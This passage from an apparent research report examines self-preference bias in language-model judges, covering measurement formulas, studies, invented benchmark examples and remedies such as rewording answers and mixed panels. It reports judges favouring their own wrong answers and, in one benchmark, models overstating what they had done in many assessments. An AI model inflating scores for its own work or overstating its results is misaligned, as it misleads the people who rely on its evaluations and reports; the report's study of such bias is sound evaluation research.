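Reference answers may help more, but they aren't always enough either. Teja and colleagues' judges had a reference answer for every question, but they were fairly small models and may have misapplied the references. Lin's stronger judges had official answers to 16 of the 24 questions, which probably left them less room to prefer their own answers. To test this properly, researchers would need to have the same judges score the same answers with and without references, then compare the excess.

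Differences between judges are probably the most important factor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, had ten models compare answers to Arena-Hard questions and calculated each model's rating under each judge. GLM-4 Flash rated itself 90% higher than the other judges did on average, while GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant average self-preference among ten judges once its analysis allowed the effect to vary between them. But an average can hide differences as large as those in *UDA*, so the makers of the invented benchmark have to test the judge they use.

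### Self-preference or family preference

K-Bench included two OpenAI models, so it could also show how GPT-5.6 Sol scored another model from its own developer. Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna second of the nine candidates, while both other judges ranked it fourth. Sol scored Luna 0.43 points below the other two judges' average, compared with 1.53 points below for the four strong candidates from other developers. This gave Luna an advantage of 1.10 points, nearly as large as the 1.32 points Sol gave itself. Much of what looks like self-preference in this judge may therefore be a preference for its model family.

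As Lin acknowledges, self-preference can't be separated from family preference when each family has only one model. The invented benchmark has this problem, but its makers could add another model from A's developer as a sixth candidate. If the main judge favoured the new model as much as it favours A, family preference would be the better explanation.

The evidence that judges favour models from their own family is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that can read images, found that models based on Qwen tended to favour each other. Nine of their 12 scores for one another were higher than expected, but coin flips would produce nine or more about 7% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured its successors, which inherited much of its training process. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant effect in any of three families after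 allowing for human ratings of the same answers.

### When the peers are wrong

The formula uses the peers' scores as a measure of quality, so it understates self-preference if the peers share the judge's bias. In the example with an excess of 0.6, the peers scored the judge's answers 0.6 higher than the others. If half of that gap came from a shared preference for the judge's style, the judge's true excess would be 0.9. Shared bias is more likely when the peers come from the same model family as the judge. Eight of the 11 models in Teja and colleagues' table were Qwen models. If Qwen judges favour each other's answers, the table understates how much each one favours its own.

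The judge may also be right when its peers are wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol scored Claude Opus 5 at 6.40, while its peers gave it 8.15 and 8.29. K-Bench's judges also recorded when a model overstated what it had done, which they did in 32.6% of assessments of Opus, 6.4% of those of GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.7% of those of Luna. A judge that penalized this fault more heavily than its peers did would favor both OpenAI models regardless of who made them, and that could be a reasonable way to judge scientific work. These records can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is right, because some of them come from GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The formula would count the difference as self-preference either way, so distinguishing the two explanations requires a standard that doesn't depend on the judges.

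## Testing for self-preference against an outside standard

The main judge in the invented benchmark scores A 0.4 points too high compared with the other judges, but this figure is only as reliable as those judges. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found a bias that its model judges seemed to share. Their ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with the model's questionnaire answers about itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour didn't. Answer length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm didn't explain the difference.

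Researchers have therefore measured self-preference against standards from outside the panel, such as human ratings or questions with checkable answers. In stricter designs, they also compare how a model judges its own answers with how it judges equally good or bad answers from other models.

### Human ratings

If people rate two answers equally but a judge scores its own one higher, the difference may be self-preference. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimate this difference with a regression, which predicts the judge's score from the human score:

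judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ (own answers only) + λ (relatives' answers only)

The constant accounts for the judge's severity, and β measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. γ measures self-preference, and λ measures family preference. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, the constant is 1 and β is 0.8. The judge should then give about 6.6 to an answer that people score 7. If it gives an average of 6.9 to its own answers of that quality, γ is 0.3.

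Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models judged all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and factual correctness. Three trained raters also scored each answer. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than predicted from the human ratings. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially on faithfulness to the source material.

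The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1. But nearly all the average scores were above 0.90, and the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about 0.02.

Noise in the human ratings can create false self-preference in this design. A noisy human score predicts the judge's score less well, so the regression makes β too small and credits only part of a real difference in quality to quality. If a fair judge tracks true quality exactly and the human scores have a reliability of R, then

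false self-preference = (1 − R) × true lead of the judge's own answers

If the experts' reliability is 0.64, as calculated earlier for two experts, a fair judge whose answers are truly 0.5 points better than average would appear to favour itself by 0.18 points. A fair judge whose answers are worse than average would appear to underrate itself.

The raters in *Play Favorites* had an average Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Noise in their scores may therefore explain some of the results for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models, and Llama 3 8B, one of the weakest. It probably doesn't explain all of them, because GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured itself without being a strong model. The results were also similar when scores from other models replaced the human ones.

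The makers of the invented benchmark could use a simpler version of this design on their 40 expert-scored answers, eight of which A wrote. Suppose the judge averages 8.0 on A's eight answers and the experts average 7.3, while on the other 32 answers the judge averages 7.0 and the experts 6.8. The excess is (8.0 − 7.3) − (7.0 − 6.8), or 0.5 points. Noise in the experts' scores doesn't bias this estimate, but makes it very imprecise. If the gaps between the judge's and experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 1.5 × √(1/8 + 1/32), or 0.59, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.7. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would require expert scores for about 225 answers, half of them written by A.

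### Verdicts from other models

Since human ratings are expensive, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use three other models as the standard: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. These "gold" judges come from different families than the judges under test. The measure, called the DBG score, is

DBG = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold judges' win rate for the same answers

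The study used 500 items from each of three datasets, covering open-ended requests, translation and truthfulness. On the open-ended requests, comparing a judge with a single peer can wrongly suggest self-preference. When Qwen 2.5 72B judged its own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins. That was more than the 50.0% Llama gave it, but less than the 54.5% the gold judges gave it, so its DBG score was −2.2 percentage points.

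Small judges had much higher DBG scores. Against the same Llama model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen 2.5 14B scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models favour themselves less and make better judges.

However, a judge can get a high DBG score by guessing. If a weak model deserves to win 8% of its comparisons and picks winners at random, it will pick itself in about 50% of them. Its DBG score will be about 42 points even though it has no preference for its own answers.

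The gold judges may also be wrong. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, they agreed with human verdicts 74% of the time. The overall win rates were close, at 66% from the gold judges and 63% from people, because many of the disagreements cancelled out. But if the gold judges and the judge under test are biased toward the same style, the gold judges' errors won't cancel out, and the DBG score will be too low.

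### Questions with a correct answer

When a question has a checkable answer, the standard doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used such questions from mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. They had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models, showing each pair in both orders.

The main measures use only pairs in which exactly one answer is correct. Self-preference is legitimate when the judge votes for its own correct answer, and harmful when it votes for its own wrong one:

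legitimate share = votes for its own correct answers/all votes for itself

harmful rate = votes for its own wrong answers/all pairs in which its own answer is wrong

Qwen 2.5 72B had a legitimate share of 97% on the mathematics problems, but also a harmful rate of 86%. Both figures can be high because the model was seldom wrong. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs:

| | Judge's own answer is correct | Judge's own answer is wrong |
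|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 960 | 40 |
| Votes for itself | 960 | 34 |

The legitimate share is 960/994, or 97%, and the harmful rate is 34/40, or 85%. The judge gives itself 99.4% of the wins when the correct figure is 96%, which is a small error. If the two models were equally good, each correct in 500 of the 1,000 pairs, the same harmful rate would give the judge 500 + 425 wins, or 92.5% instead of 50%. A high legitimate share against weak opponents is therefore weak evidence that the judge can fairly compare models of similar strength.

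Models that answered more questions correctly were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three kinds of task. But when they were wrong, stronger models tended to choose their own answers more often than weaker ones did, most clearly in mathematics and factual knowledge.

A judge that votes for its own mistakes might accept the same mistakes in anyone's answer, as in the telephone lease example. The harmful rate can't distinguish this from self-preference. Doing so requires comparing the judge's votes for its own mistakes with its votes for other models' mistakes.

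### Wrong answers from other models

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, make this comparison. They first find a question on which the judge's answer was worse than some other model's, and measure how likely the judge is to vote for its own answer anyway. They then replace the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also worse, and have the judge compare it with the same better answer:

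excess = probability of voting for its own worse answer − probability of voting for another model's worse answer

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12 and the judge answered 15. If the judge prefers its own 15 to the 12, but also prefers a third model's 15 to the 12, the preference probably comes from a mistake about the problem. If the judge prefers its own wrong answers 50% of the time and other models' wrong answers 40% of the time, the excess is 10 percentage points.

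Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier designs in this way, including the two by Chen's teams, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant, and on average only 10.4% of the measured self-preference was left.

That average includes many negative results, which offset the positive ones. Among the results that stayed significant, about a quarter of the original self-preference remained on average, and some judges still had a large self-preference. Llama 3.3 70B was 23 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answers to factual questions than for another model's. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the gap in mathematics was 20 points, although this comes from only 20 examples.

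The new comparison also reversed the earlier finding about size. The table covers Qwen 2.5 judges on open-ended requests for which the better answer always came from Llama 3.1 70B.

| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
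| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The 0.5B model, which had a DBG score of 41.7, was guessing. The 32B model made far fewer mistakes, but it was twice as likely to make one in its own favour as in another model's.

Some of this excess could come from the choice of replacement answers. If the 32B model's answers were only slightly worse than Llama's and the replacements were much worse, even a fair judge would vote for the 32B model's answers more often. Roytburg and colleagues also used replacements only from models of similar overall accuracy, and got consistent but less precise results. Leaving out replacements from the judge's own developer also made little difference.

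The same problem can hide self-preference. GPT-4 chose its own worse news summaries 47% of the time and other models' worse summaries 70% of the time. The other models' summaries came from DeepSeek-V3 and two models with 405 billion parameters, all released well after GPT-4. GPT-4 may have underrated its own summaries, or the newer models' summaries may have been better.

### Mistakes that the judge can't see

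The dispute over how much self-preference is real depends partly on what the measurement is for. Roytburg and colleagues want to know whether a judge treats its own answers specially, but benchmark makers need to know whether the judge's own model gets a higher score than it deserves, which can happen even if the judge treats all models' answers alike.

Suppose A and B each get 40 of 200 questions wrong, and 15 of those questions are the same. The judge is the same model as A, so A's 40 wrong answers are all on questions that the judge can't answer. On these questions it accepts half of all wrong answers, whoever wrote them. On other questions it accepts only a tenth. It therefore accepts 20 of A's wrong answers, but only 10 of B's:

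15 × 0.5 + 25 × 0.1 = 10

The judge credits A with 180 correct answers and B with 170, although both answered 160 correctly. The excess in Roytburg and colleagues' test would be zero, because the judge is equally lenient towards any wrong answer to the same question. Comparing the judge's scores with human ratings would reveal A's advantage.

The 89.6% of self-preference that disappeared in the test is therefore not all harmless. Some of it came from guessing, which helps weak candidates in general, but some could be an advantage of this kind, which helps the judge's own model most. Correct reference answers should reduce both, because the judge no longer has to solve the problem itself.

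### Pairs of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare only answers that are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 open-ended requests. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a scale from 0 to 10. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The measure is

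self-preference = share of pairs in which it picks its own answer both times − baseline

For the baseline, the judge compares equally good answers from two other models. The researchers designate one of the two in advance and count how often the judge picks it both times. Five of the results are:

| Judge | Picks its own answer both times | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 |
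| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 0.395 | 0.371 | 0.024 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.236 | 0.388 | −0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models clearly favoured their own answers, nine clearly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Seven models failed a basic competence test, which required them to pick a much better answer at least 80% of the time, so their results mean little. Of the 13 that passed, six favoured themselves, four favoured others and three were close to neutral.

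The quality of a model's own answers had no clear relationship with its self-preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both wrote good answers and could recognise them, yet their self-preference scores were at opposite ends of the table. A newer version of a model could also be more biased than an older one. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a self-preference of 0.226, compared with 0.024 for the earlier version in the table.

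Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for things like length and style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Because the designated answer is arbitrary, a judge with a strong preference for long answers will pick that answer about half the time when its verdict stays the same after the order is swapped. If the judge also writes long answers, it will pick its own much more often than that. The baseline mainly corrects for judges that change their verdict when the order changes.

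The answers in each pair may not be equally good either. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the difference that the study treated as negligible. Three experts checked 1,000 answers, chosen because they were hard to tell apart in quality, and grouped those they considered equally good. Their groups matched the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

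When scores are this noisy and a strong model's answer ties with a weak model's, the strong model's answer is probably still a little better, because its score is more likely to have been unluckily low. A strong model that judges fairly would therefore seem to favour its own answers. This makes the negative result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 more striking, but Claude could be right that its answers were worse, and GPT-5 and Gemini could have overrated them.

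### Models' own work and better human work

All these studies use judges from 2025 or earlier. Researchers could test newer judges on real work, such as the tasks that the research organisation Epoch AI takes from its staff's jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes these tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch holds the models to the standards it expects of people.

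*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard for employees in the November round. Human work that meets that standard could therefore serve as the better answer in a test of these models as judges. If a model preferred its own report to a better one by a person, this would suggest harmful self-preference on a task much closer to real work than a benchmark question.

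But this would be limited evidence of self-preference, because the same model might also prefer another model's report to the person's, which would suggest that it prefers model-written work in general. A general preference would matter when a judge compares models with people, but it wouldn't put one model ahead of another in a ranking. To separate the two preferences, researchers would need to have the models compare the human work with equally flawed work from other models, as Roytburg and colleagues did with wrong answers. The number of tasks is also small, at 11 for the October round according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

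### Which findings hold up

Stricter designs don't support the claim that model judges generally favour themselves. About half of the earlier results were no longer significant when Roytburg and colleagues added their comparison, and more of Yang and colleagues' models underrated their own answers than overrated them. The ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* showed no self-preference on average, but they judged sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list, rather than written answers, without being told which model had made each selection. After the study controlled for quality and severity, the judges slightly favoured other models' selections.

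The claim that some judges favour themselves is much better supported. Qwen 2.5 72B had an excess of 20 points in mathematics, 19 in factual knowledge and 10 in programming, even compared with its votes for other models' wrong answers. These tasks have correct answers, so a shared taste among judges can't explain the results. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, the 95% confidence interval was 0.26 to 0.35, so its result isn't due to chance. It could still reflect a difference in taste from the two models that set the standard.

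A model's capability doesn't reliably predict its self-preference. DBG scores fell as model size increased, the excess self-preference measured by Roytburg and colleagues rose, and Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship. The DBG result is the least convincing because the score counts guessing as self-preference. The other two results conflict, so there is no good basis for assuming that a stronger model will be a fairer or less fair judge.

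Later studies have retested few of the results on individual models with an equally strict design. The Claude family shows how hard it is to compare them:

| Claude judge | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human ratings | Favoured itself |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Equal scores from two other models | Favoured others |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Other judges' rankings | Both favoured themselves |

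The last row comes from the medical study by Ansari and colleagues. It tested the newest models of the three studies, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had no standard from outside the panel. The differences between rows could come from the models, the tasks or the methods. Ansari and colleagues' result could also reflect mistakes that a judge fails to detect in its own answers.

### A test with the benchmark's own wrong answers

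The makers of the invented benchmark can't afford expert scores for 225 answers, but they can test the judge on the questions that have reference answers. Someone first marks which of the five candidates' answers to these questions are wrong. This takes less expertise than scoring from 0 to 10, because the correct answer is already known.

The makers then take the questions that both A and at least one other candidate got wrong. Suppose there are 25, and the judge gives A's wrong answers 4.1 points on average and the others' wrong answers 3.4, a difference of 0.7. If the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the average difference is 1.5/√25, or 0.3, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 0.7.

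A's wrong answers might still deserve higher scores because they are closer to being right. The makers can check this with the scores Judges 2 and 3 already gave. If those judges also score A's wrong answers 0.3 points higher than the others', the main judge's excess falls to 0.4 points.

Comparing the candidates only on questions both got wrong would miss the advantage A gets if its mistakes are on the questions the judge is worst at grading. The makers should therefore also calculate the share of each candidate's wrong answers that received 8 points or more, using all the questions with reference answers. If the judge gave such scores to 20% of A's wrong answers but only 5% of B's, A would have an advantage, whatever the cause.

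A good result on this test wouldn't rule out self-preference on the remaining questions. The judge's prompt included the correct answer for every question in the test, which should make it easier for the judge to see mistakes in its own answers. On questions without a reference answer, the judge has only the rubric, so any self-preference is likely to be stronger, and measuring it would require more expert scores.

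## Why judges favour their own answers and what reduces it

A judge may favour its own answers because it recognises them, finds their wording predictable or agrees with their claims, or because the prompt names their author. These causes call for different remedies. Deleting the author's name doesn't stop a judge from recognising an answer or finding its wording predictable, and even after the answer is reworded, the judge may still agree with its mistakes.

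### Recognising its own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further on a small set of examples) to recognise their own news summaries. The better the models recognised their summaries, the more they favoured them. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks as a control, since any extra training might change a model's preferences.

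This was early evidence of a cause, but the models tested are now old, and much of the self-preference reported at the time has since disappeared in studies that control for answer quality.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found a similar link in newer models. Their judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each answer consisted of an option and a short explanation. In the 6,669 cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, judges were more likely to choose their own answer if they had identified it as theirs in a separate test (correlation 0.63).

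However, a judge asked which of two answers it wrote may simply pick the one it agrees with. It would then pick the same answer as the better one, so the results of the two tests would correlate even if recognition had no effect on preference. Self-preference doesn't seem to require recognition either. Mistral Small 24B identified its own answers only 8.3% of the time, yet it chose its own wrong answer over a correct one in 73% of cases.

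### Finding its own wording predictable

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the judge gives each token in the answer, based on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity would be 2, and if every probability were 0.1, it would be 10. A model mostly writes tokens it considers likely, so its own answers tend to have low perplexity when it judges them. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written them.

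A judge could favour its own answers because it recognises them or because they are familiar to it. These explanations can be tested by comparing the judge's answers with another model's answers of equal quality and perplexity. The judge should still prefer its own if recognition is the cause, but should have no preference if familiarity is the cause.

Another way to separate them is to keep the answer the same and change only the author stated in the prompt. The wording is equally familiar either way, so familiarity can't explain a change in the score.

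### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* did this with ten judges and the sets of story requirements described earlier. Each judge scored 80 sets from 1 to 7 under two labels. One prompt called the set "your own selection", and the other attributed it to "another language model". Half of the sets really were the judge's own, and the judge had scored both halves similarly without labels.

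Judges scored sets 0.43 points higher on average when the sets were labelled as the judge's own ("own") than when they were labelled as another model's ("other"). The real author made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten judges favoured the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label.

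The effect was smaller when the judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

The study also argues that familiarity is not an important cause. Each model selected requirements in a characteristic way, and a simple classifier could identify the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but the judges didn't favour their own sets when there were no labels. This is weak evidence against familiarity because the models chose from ready-made sentences, so no judge could find its own wording in them. The label results also don't show that judges work out the author when the prompt doesn't name one.

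Judges that see real model names can also be influenced by the models' reputations. Saraf, Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* that the name Claude raised scores from three commercial judges and the name Gemini lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself and Gemini to underrate itself, although both reacted to the names in the same way as the other judges.

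### Sharing beliefs and training data

To remove differences in style, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Self-preference rose, although it should have fallen if style were the only cause. With no difference in style left, the judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with.

A judge could favour its own answers without recognising them. A reader commenting on a summary of the paper by Panickssery and colleagues pointed out that a judge in effect answers the question again, and two attempts by the same model are more likely to agree than attempts by different models.

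But style still mattered in another test. Mahbub and Feng had the judge write an explanation for the other model's correct option, while the other model wrote one for the wrong option the judge had originally chosen. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, while the two weaker judges became less likely to. Style and belief can therefore favour different answers, and which has more influence depends on the judge.

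Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing model, and the new model may pick up the existing model's phrasing and mistakes. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the judge is related to the model that wrote a candidate's training data. According to the summary in *Same-family LLM judge bias is real* (Kantamneni, 2026), judges favoured the related candidate in all three situations tested: when the judge and the model that wrote the data were the same, when one inherited from the other, and when they only belonged to the same family.

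Shared training may also explain why LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects its image and language parts, and LLaVA-OneVision's training data includes image descriptions written by a version of LLaVA-NeXT. The study also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other, although they come from different developers. Nobody outside the two companies can tell whether shared training data explains this.

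Judges don't always strongly favour models similar to themselves. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) had models trained to have different characters score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but seems to have affected its standards much more than its preference for similar models. Judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family, and coming from the same family didn't help them recognise the author's character.

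### When applicants and employers use the same model

Self-preference could have practical consequences in hiring, where applicants use language models to write résumés and employers use them to choose between applicants. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common. Several models wrote new versions of the opening summary, and each model then chose between its own version and the person's. The measure was

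bias = probability of choosing its own − probability of choosing the other

GPT-4o had a bias of 82%, meaning it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the person's about 9%. The five larger models had biases of 67% to 82% after adjustment for length, tone and other measurable features of the writing. These features only partly capture quality, but in a smaller test, three of the models also chose their own summaries when human raters had preferred the person's.

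Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations. The judge picked four résumés from a set of ten, in which people had written five of the summaries and the judge had written the other five. Résumés with the judge's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

Every model-written résumé in the simulation was by the judge itself, so some of this advantage may come from a general preference for model-written text. Biases were much weaker when judges compared their own summaries with another model's. DeepSeek-V3's bias towards its own summaries was 12% in comparisons with GPT-4o and 15.5% with Llama 3.3 70B, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. When human ratings were the standard, none of these three models significantly favoured itself over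 another model. These smaller figures are more relevant to a benchmark that compares only models.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | What the remedy leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt names the author | Remove names | The answer's style and content |
| The judge recognises or prefers its own style | Reword the answers | Shared beliefs |
| One overall impression decides the verdict | Judge each criterion separately | Preferences that affect every criterion |
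| The judge repeats its own mistakes | Supply a verified reference answer | Questions without a correct answer |
| The judge and candidate share training | Exclude related judges | Preferences common to all models |

Removing names takes almost no effort, and the results with labels are a good reason to do it. But K-Bench hid the names, and GPT-5.6 Sol still favoured its own answers. An answer without a name keeps its typical phrases, length, layout and way of opening, all of which can make it recognisable or familiar to the model that wrote it.

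Xu and colleagues told the judges not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a résumé. Llama 3.3 70B's bias against human summaries fell from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's fell only from 82% to 61% and DeepSeek-V3's from 72% to 60%. The instruction is easy to try, but the makers would need to measure its effect on their own judge.

### Rewording the answers

Mahbub and Feng also tried a much smaller change than paraphrasing, in which a model that wasn't one of the judges replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. In a follow-up test with four more judges, this made the judges choose the correct answer over their own wrong one 3 to 7 percentage points more often. Three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

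The synonyms probably didn't work by making the answers worse. Human raters compared 500 pairs of original and altered answers and found no difference in quality, and the changes affected judges much less when the answers were by other models. But reduced recognition may not be the whole explanation. Mistral Small made the largest gain, 6.7 points, although its ability to identify its own answers fell by only 1.2 points.

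Rewording can also make a judge less accurate when its own answer is right. Across all cases, whether the judge's own answer was right or wrong, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4 points, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.1 for Llama 4 Maverick.

Code is easier to reword safely, because a program can check that the new version still works. When Mahbub and Feng restyled code written by Llama 3.3 70B, the model chose GPT-4o's correct solution over its own wrong one 50% of the time, up from 39%. The samples were small, and restyling did not improve Llama 3.1 70B's judgments in comparisons with GPT-4o.

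For the invented benchmark, rewording makes more sense as a test than as a correction. The rubric includes clarity, so correcting scores this way would mean grading candidates on wording that isn't theirs. The makers could have an unrelated model reword a sample of answers by A and B, then have all three judges score both versions. If A's lead over B shrank under the main judge but not under the others, A's wording would probably be part of the reason the main judge scores A highly. If A's lead didn't change, shared beliefs or a real difference in quality would be a more likely explanation.

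### Judging one criterion at a time

A familiar style might raise a judge's opinion of everything about an answer, including its accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of the five criteria won the comparison.

Separate verdicts reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four judges with strong self-preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat accounted for most of the improvement, with a reduction of 69.9%, so the other three must have averaged less than 20%. Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before the verdict was less effective and sometimes slightly increased the bias. Separate verdicts also require more computation per comparison. The test covered only pairwise comparison, so it isn't clear that the method would help with scores from 0 to 10.

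K-Bench showed that a detailed rubric isn't enough on its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) examined the problem in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* cites their work as further evidence that self-preference occurs across different kinds of evaluation.

When many different answers would be good, reference answers don't always help either. When the image-caption judges saw captions written by people, GPT-4o's self-preference fell from 1.08 to 0.55 on the study's standardised scale, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 1.84 to 2.64. A reference caption doesn't rule out other captions the way a verified figure rules out other answers to an accounting question.

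### Excluding related judges

Mahbub and Feng recommend the most direct remedy, which is not to let a model judge its own answers. This works whether the cause is style, belief or both. Models closely related to the candidates should be excluded too, including any known to have produced a candidate's training data. Developers often don't publish which models they used for this, so some related judges may remain.

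Excluding the strongest judge may mean using one that makes more mistakes, so the makers should compare any replacement's scores with the experts' before relying on it.

If a panel of judges scores the answers, the makers can drop only the scores that judges gave themselves. This can create a new bias, as the scores for A and B show:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all three judges | 7.73 | 7.73 |
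| Main judge dropped for A only | 7.65 | 7.73 |
| Main judge dropped for both | 7.65 | 7.75 |

Suppose the main judge had scored every answer a point lower. If the makers dropped its scores only for A, B's average would fall to 7.40 while A's stayed at 7.65, and A would move into first place only because the harsh judge's scores didn't count for it. Dropping the main judge for every candidate prevents this and puts B ahead by 0.1 points, although two judges are too few to settle such a small gap.

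When every judge on the panel is also one of the models being tested, excluding them all would leave no judges. Evaluators can instead use each judge's scores for models outside the panel to estimate how harsh or lenient it is, adjust its scores accordingly, and then drop the scores that judges gave their own answers.

### Mixed panels

A panel that includes judges' scores for their own answers reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* combined five judges' scores, with weights chosen to match human ratings. The panel's preference for GPT-4o's captions was 0.23, compared with 1.08 when GPT-4o was the only judge. For InternVL2.5 8B, the figure fell from 3.03 to 0.34. The panel agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did on one dataset (a Kendall's tau of 0.564 against 0.561) and slightly less well on another (0.590 against 0.615). The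 panel needed five judgments for every caption instead of one.

The other members of a panel have to be competent. In the hiring study, Xu and colleagues combined each large judge with two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and took the majority vote. GPT-4o's bias against human summaries fell from 82% to 30%, which looks like a great success. But suppose the two small models had picked at random. Both would choose GPT-4o's summary a quarter of the time, and half the time they would split and leave the decision to GPT-4o. The panel would then choose GPT-4o's summary with a probability of

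0.25 + 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.705

That is a bias of 41%, so most of the reduction could have come from guessing. A panel that includes guesses would also be worse at recognising a better summary. Any test of a remedy should therefore measure accuracy as well as bias.

Giving copies of one model different roles doesn't make them a mixed panel. Kantamneni describes a system in which four copies of Claude Opus review proposals, each in a different role, such as chief architect or applied researcher. The roles may lead the copies to look for different faults, but if one of them favours a proposal because Claude wrote it, the others may well do the same.

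## Correcting scores with the expert sample and reporting the result

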